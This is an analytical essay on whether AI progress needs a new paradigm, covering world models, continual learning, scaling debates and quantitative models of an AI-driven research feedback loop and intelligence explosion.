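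It is less clear whether language models build internal models of the world. Learning to predict text can produce one, but it may be flawed even when the predictions are good. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to play. In a later experiment, a model gave almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets. A model with such a map could easily fail when a road closes.

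LeCun's approach has had modest results so far. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen. According to Transformer, planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a different complaint. Language models learn mainly from what people wrote, whereas animals learn from the consequences of their own actions. With Andrew Barto, Sutton described a way to do this called temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists later found in the brain's dopamine system. The learner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how well things will go from each situation *s*, and corrects it after every step:

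*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. *V* is called a value function. A chess player who loses a queen knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

Sutskever says that simple reinforcement learning for language models lacks a value function. A model may take thousands of steps before a grader scores the result, and that one score is then used to train every step. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks anything they can do can also be done without them, only more slowly. If he's right, adding them would make training cheaper but wouldn't remove a limit on what models can learn.

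One test of Sutton's view is whether a machine can become highly capable without human examples. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, did so in chess and other board games, where the rules are exact and practice games are easy to generate. David Silver, who led that work, raised over $1 billion in 2026 to try the same approach more widely, but his company has no product yet. Current language models learn by trial and error on mathematics and programming, but most of their knowledge still comes from human text. They also struggle in open-ended situations where it's unclear what to reward.

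A related gap is continual learning. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so anything it learns on a job has to fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or some 50 hours of reading. Models can also save notes and look them up later, but an employee with six months' experience has usually gained skills that notes wouldn't fully capture.

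Steven Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people won't turn it into a continual learner. Imitation can teach a model what people already know, but people also change as they work. According to readers' comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he also believes that reinforcement learning after the imitation stage can't fix this. One commenter replied that the obstacle might be economic, because companies release new models every few months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade.

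Another commenter pointed out that continual learning is of little use if it's slow. A person might need 5 to 10 demonstrations to learn an office task. A machine that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000, which few managers would accept. A fair test would give a model an unfamiliar job and measure how many corrections it needs before it stops repeating a mistake. Frozen models would do badly once the corrections no longer fit in the context window.

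Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and he and Patel agreed that this second student would have the better career. Sutskever also suspects that companies choose training tasks that resemble the published tests, which would help explain why test scores have improved more than usefulness has.

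Evolution may have given people their advantage by building much of the necessary knowledge into the brain. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which our ancestors never did. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning and that machines could have it too. He says he has ideas about how it works but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He also admits that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

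### New puzzles and old rules

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. By this definition, a chess program that beats everyone after millions of practice games may have great skill but little intelligence. His puzzles are meant to test this efficiency by having the player work out a new rule each time from only a few examples.

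Language models did badly on the original puzzles for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, but in December of that year OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored about 76%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, though he said it wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy ones. The designers then made harder versions. On the latest, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra still falls well short of people with the standard harness.

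That remaining gap is evidence for Chollet's diagnosis, but models are closing such gaps faster. They took about five years to solve the first set of puzzles and got more than halfway on the latest in six months. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar puzzles, which hiding the test questions can't entirely rule out. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a new paradigm is needed, because learning a whole profession takes far more than learning the rules of a small game.

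Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to variables. Someone who learns that *x* + 0 = *x* can apply it to any number. In the 1990s, Marcus showed that a simple network trained to copy binary numbers ending in 0 failed on numbers ending in 1. Its training examples never had a 1 in the last position, and nothing in its design made it apply the rule from the other positions to that one.

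Current systems work around many such failures by writing a program and running it. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes this as a return to classical symbolic tools. If this counts as the hybrid that Marcus wanted, he was right that models needed symbolic tools, but adding them caused little delay because companies connected existing software to their models.

In 2022 Marcus proposed harder tests when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. They include following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Models have made great progress on the last test. Cooking depends on robots as well as reasoning, so failing that test would be weak evidence against superintelligence.

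Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, makes a stronger claim than Marcus. He thinks a language model can only recombine what it has stored, and that inventing new concepts requires a symbolic system whose concepts can change. His company, Unreasonable Labs, says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's staff gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and thought the result looked similar. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such structures for decades. The example therefore doesn't show that Cao's method can do anything a language model can't.

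### How many researchers expect scaling to fail

The most quoted evidence for the first premise is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, although people often describe the result as being about language models.

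The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with physical bodies, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Researchers with a stake in symbolic methods may have been especially likely to answer that question.

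The result is still good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers in early 2025. It's weaker evidence today, because the respondents hadn't seen the next year and a half of progress. It also isn't evidence for or against the second premise, because the question was only about scaling up existing methods. Someone who expected a small change to those methods to produce AGI within three years could have answered "very unlikely".

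In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones: Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also notes that scaling laws reliably predict only loss, not results on actual tasks.

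Comparing parameters makes the difference look larger than it is. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Using the rule that training takes 6*ND* operations,

Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The smaller model performed better with less than a twentieth of the parameters and about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's view that better data and methods can matter more than size. But this doesn't show that compute has stopped helping. To test that, we should compare models built with the same methods, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 clearly outperformed the 8-billion one.

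### What the move to reasoning models proves

Skeptics and optimists both cite the reasoning models of late 2024 as evidence. Skeptics point out that developers had to change course when larger models disappointed them. Optimists point out that the next method was ready in time, since OpenAI released o1 two months before the press reported the disappointment.

The two claims are compatible. Skeptics were right that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, wasn't enough for the progress that followed. In Fortune (2025), Marcus wrote that he had always known scaling couldn't last forever. But anyone who inferred from this that AI would soon stall was wrong, because the second premise was false. Sutskever describes the change as a move from one kind of scaling to another.

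It's harder to know how relevant this case is to the next obstacle. Reasoning models use the same basic network as earlier language models and still begin by learning to predict text. Researchers already knew about reinforcement learning and had found by 2022 that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. OpenAI combined these ideas and made them work at scale. The case is therefore good evidence that companies can quickly exploit existing ideas, but weak evidence that they can quickly find new ones.

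The shift to reasoning models also left some of the alleged gaps open. Sutskever made his complaint about generalisation more than a year after o1 came out, and models still don't learn continually. If one of those gaps limits how capable models can become, reasoning models have improved performance without raising that limit.

Forecasts by company leaders don't help much here. In late 2024, AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called it premature to declare model scaling dead, and said that the leaders' changes of mind showed the folly of trusting their predictions. They have changed their minds again since. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company knew how to build AGI. Fourteen months later, according to Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Altman bet that researchers would find another architecture as big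 an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That isn't quite the concession Marcus's title claims, since Altman could expect a better design without thinking that AGI requires it.

### How long a replacement might take

How soon a new paradigm will arrive depends on what counts as one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the common ancestor of language models and AGI lies. LeCun would keep deep learning but abandon language models. Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Few skeptics would abandon neural networks altogether, since the brain is itself one.

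Alexander then estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that the next advance of a given size arrives within *s* years is

*s*/(*t* + *s*),

where *t* is the number of years since the last one. He gives the even-chance and 25% figures for the transformer and deep learning, and the same formula gives the rest of the table.

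| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance it arrives within | Even chance within | 25% chance it takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

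Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer or deep learning should see a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years. This fairly answers anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as a reason to stop worrying. But the same rule also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years, which he discusses less.

The rule is also crude. It depends on which advances go on the list, and people choose those in hindsight. It gives the wait for the next big advance, which may not supply what's missing. Suppose someone is 90% sure that present methods will fail, and thinks one advance as big as the transformer would be enough. The chance of having an adequate method within ten years is then

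0.1 + 0.9 × 10/19 ≈ 57%.

If they think two such advances are necessary, and researchers look for both at the same time and independently, the figure falls to about 35%. A skeptic can therefore strengthen the second premise by showing that several advances are missing. But the diagnoses above overlap, since a system that generalised as well as a person would probably also adapt well to new puzzles and learn quickly on the job.

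Alexander also argues that a new method would catch up quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use the computing capacity they built. He expects companies to stick with language models while scaling works. If it stops working, he predicts that they will spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, and that progress will then continue from where it left off.

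Sutskever's account of past discoveries partly supports this. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, on two GPUs, and the original transformer experiments used no more than 64, so testing a good idea needn't require a huge data centre. But he thinks the field is now short of ideas, because the success of scaling led everyone to work on the same thing. He says there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Extra computing power can't shorten the search much if nobody knows what to try, and his own estimate of 5 to 20 years is far longer than a few months.

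Some money is already going into alternatives. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion, and LeCun's company, Silver's company and World Labs, which works on world models, have each raised at least $1 billion. Their combined total of about $6 billion is less than 1% of the $725 billion that four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. This total excludes large companies' own research on alternatives. OpenAI, for example, recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to look into new architectures. If scaling stalled, large companies would greatly increase the funding for alternatives by moving even a small part of their budgets there.

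But existing chips might not suit the new method. In an earlier essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they fit the available hardware. Today's AI chips are built for the large matrix multiplications that transformers need. A method with irregular calculations or constantly changing parameters could run poorly on them, and designing and manufacturing new chips takes years.

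Data could cause a delay too. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, compares today's models to GPT-2. Improving them takes far more data, ideally first-person videos of everyday tasks, which are much harder to get than text. Some companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. If LeCun is right about what's missing, collecting the data could take years even after the method works. If Sutskever is right, the new method would need much less data than current ones, and companies could probably use it soon after someone found it.

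## Testing whether AI research done by AI offsets diminishing returns

The best reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that AI could do much of the work of finding better methods. If each improvement takes more research than the last, progress slows only when the supply of research grows too slowly, and better AI increases that supply. In this research feedback loop, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

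The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Runaway progress won't begin if the difficulty of designing the next generation grows faster than the machines' design ability, though many people still assume it begins once machines can do AI research.

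### Harder ideas and more researchers

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had also fallen in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

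The philosopher David Thorstad used this result in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that an intelligence explosion requires machines to keep making large improvements to themselves, and that falling research productivity should make this hard to sustain.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but chips are a poor example for his argument. Over the roughly 40 years that Bloom's group studied, transistor density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Research can get much harder while extra effort still produces large gains, so the question is whether extra effort in AI research produces large enough gains.

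### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Economists usually describe this with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. For AI, let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the research effort. Then

yearly growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps at any moment, since doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

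When people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

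The table works this out for β = 1, with a first doubling that takes one year.

| Who does the research | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, λ = 1.2 | 13% less | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| AI, λ = 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| AI, λ = 0.7 | 23% more | 30 years | about 270 years |
| A fixed number of people | 100% more | about 1,000 years | about a million years |

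In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula predicts infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. That can't happen, so something outside the formula would have to stop the growth. The third row is the case skeptics have in mind. Progress slows down a lot in that case, but it is still far faster than in the last row, where nobody adds researchers.

Researchers try to measure the ratio λ/β, usually called *r*. If research effort doubles and stays doubled, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^*r*. When *r* is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the effort.

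### Measuring the returns to software research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates *r* for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent increases in computing time and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The resulting estimate of *r* was 0.83, slightly below the threshold of 1, but with a standard error of 0.15, the true value could be above it.

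The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were all above 1, but they are much weaker evidence. In each case Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measured effort by counting people who had published relevant papers. Some of the estimates also concern how much data or training a program needs, while the formula requires a measure of how efficiently it runs.

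Returns to research look much higher in software than in general. For the US economy, Bloom's group found *r* ≈ 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. At those values, doubling all research would eventually raise productivity by only about 20 to 25%. If AI research had returns that low, the feedback loop would fade quickly.

Later work hasn't settled whether *r* is above or below 1, and the evidence doesn't justify confidence either way. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, thought it possible that *r* exceeds 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill present estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall both above and below 1. They warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

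### Experiments need chips too

The formula counts only the thinking in research, but AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a product, and 10% for final training runs. A million artificial researchers with the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

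How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose effort equals the square root of thinking times the square root of experimental compute. If experimental compute stays fixed, doubling the thinking raises effort by only 41%, and λ = 1.2 works like λ = 0.6. Each doubling would then take 32% more time than the last instead of 13% less, so a shortage of chips for experiments would be enough to make progress slow down instead of speeding up.

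If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, and can't skip any of the experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of research.

Better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of the same size on the same hardware. This works well if researchers can use small experiments to predict how large models will behave. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, the experiments grow as those models do and use up the saved compute.

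Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute researchers for experimental compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. As a fairly cheap way to learn more, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the chips, and with both.

Some historical evidence supports the hardware objection. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because more computing lets researchers try more complicated ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper led by Hans Gundlach, found that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If that is always true of good algorithms, a laboratory without new chips would get little benefit from brilliant new ideas.

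But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work well with less computing power.

### How strong the loop is now

Judging by laboratories' own figures, AI almost certainly now helps with AI research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1% at the start.

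None of these figures measures how much faster the research is going. Longer code isn't necessarily better, and a company that devotes 100 times as much of its computing to AI programmers doesn't make 100 times as many discoveries. The companies also chose what to publish.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

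(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1.

For the first term, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability) by the growth of research effort. They assume both have tripled each year, so the first term is 1. The third term is about 6.5, because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of 2.7. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that a model that scores one ECI point higher has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

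They then estimated how much each point has actually added. In early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster at all. About a year later, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points, so each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

That is below 15%, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

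The 9% is almost certainly too high as an average for the period. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also depends on more than staff. One study attributed roughly a third of model-development costs to researchers' pay. If staff account for the same share of research effort, quadrupling their productivity raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

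The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table shows how the threshold would change under each estimate if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

| Type of progress measured | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
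|---|---|---|
| Text-prediction training, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Text-prediction training, largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Text-prediction training, the estimate behind the 15% threshold | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining loop, but 3% still wouldn't. The threshold would also rise if research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it may have been.

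The bigger weakness is that 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the main threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining for most of 2025, but it's a poor guide to the latest models.

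More recently, METR found that Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, which is harder to reconcile with a weak feedback loop. Suppose training compute kept growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold. If the index rises with the logarithm of their product, algorithms would have to be improving more than three times as fast as before to explain the faster rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may have increased its training compute unusually quickly, which outsiders can't check.

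Even a doubled pace wouldn't show that the loop is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. Forecasts of automation also differ from forecasts of acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In 2025, METR asked forecasters for the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because an AI could build its successor without help and still take as long as people do.

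### A loop that improves only some abilities

The loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper and at other work that computers can check, while hardly improving at management or medicine.

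That outcome would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, even if the loop were very strong. But narrow progress could become broad. A system built only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples and keep learning while in use, which is much of what today's models lack.

The loop could also stall within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts are also near a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly uses up the easy improvements, then progress slows until AI learns to make the harder ones.

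### What a fading loop could still achieve

Even if *r* < 1, AI could speed up software progress substantially, because companies could put a great many artificial researchers to work at once. In the slowing case described earlier, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, if research effort jumps tenfold when AI takes over, progress starts at 10^0.7, or about five times, the old pace. It slows with every doubling of software efficiency, but software becomes about 215 times as efficient before progress falls back to the old pace.

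If the old pace was one doubling a year, this takes about three and a half years instead of nearly eight. On a logarithmic scale, it closes about two fifths of a millionfold gap without any new chips. The calculation assumes that laboratories have enough computing power for the extra experiments, so the real gain could be much smaller.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate the size of the effect more carefully. They guessed that fully automated research had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. Their result depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they estimated by asking various people to guess. In reply to critics, Davidson called that estimate especially speculative and agreed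 that its range should be much wider, which would make very large explosions more likely.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a loop that eventually runs out of easy discoveries. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and gets into the next AI model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. But in this model each approach to building AI has a ceiling, and σ grows without limit as capability approaches it, so the number always eventually falls below 1. A major new idea could raise the ceiling and start the process again.

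He simulated several strengths of feedback. He placed AGI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way, and set the speed so that AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback.

| Strength of feedback, *a* | When the reproduction number is above 1 | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | never | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | for a while before AGI | 13 | 12 |
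| 6 | until some time after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev says these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The second row is the most useful for judging the skeptical argument, because its loop is always too weak to amplify itself, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no loop. The model can't show that superintelligence is achievable, because Burtsev assumed that it lies below the ceiling. If it were above the ceiling, a stronger loop would only bring AI to the ceiling sooner.

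His model also shows why a newly self-amplifying loop could be hard to notice. When the reproduction number is just above 1, the gains grow so slowly that they look like ordinary progress. Companies can also exceed the threshold together even if none exceeds it alone. If each of two companies turns a gain of 1 into a further 0.7 for itself and 0.4 for its rival, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Estimates based on a single company, such as the 9% figure, could therefore miss part of the loop.

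### When hardware sets the pace

Burtsev then adds a limit on physical capacity. Better software may make a more capable system possible, but nobody can run it until there are enough chips and power. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and capacity grows by about 28% a year. He uses the scenario with *a* = 3, where software takes about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence.

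If, when AGI arrives, the world has eight times as much computing capacity as AGI needs, capacity has to grow another 12.5-fold. That takes about 10 years, so hardware causes no delay. If the world has only twice as much, capacity has to grow 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years and delays superintelligence by about four years.

Growth of 28% a year is very slow by recent standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take a little over three years, so hardware wouldn't delay the 12-year scenario. But in the fastest scenario, where software takes less than six months, waiting for hardware would make the transition about seven times as long. The stronger the research feedback loop, the more the date of the transition depends on how quickly companies can build chips,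 power plants and data centres.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. In one, AI could design better chips, and in the other, AI and robots could build more chip factories. There is also a simpler loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, although investors still fund most of the companies' spending.

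With these loops included, acceleration doesn't require *r* to exceed 1 for software alone, and Epoch AI considers acceleration much easier to achieve. The loops also weaken Dettmers's argument that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, since AI would help produce those resources.

The physical loops are much slower, though. A laboratory can copy a better algorithm to all its computers in a day, but a chip factory takes years to build. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* includes extra costs for expanding capacity quickly. Local opposition can also get projects cancelled, as happened to at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.
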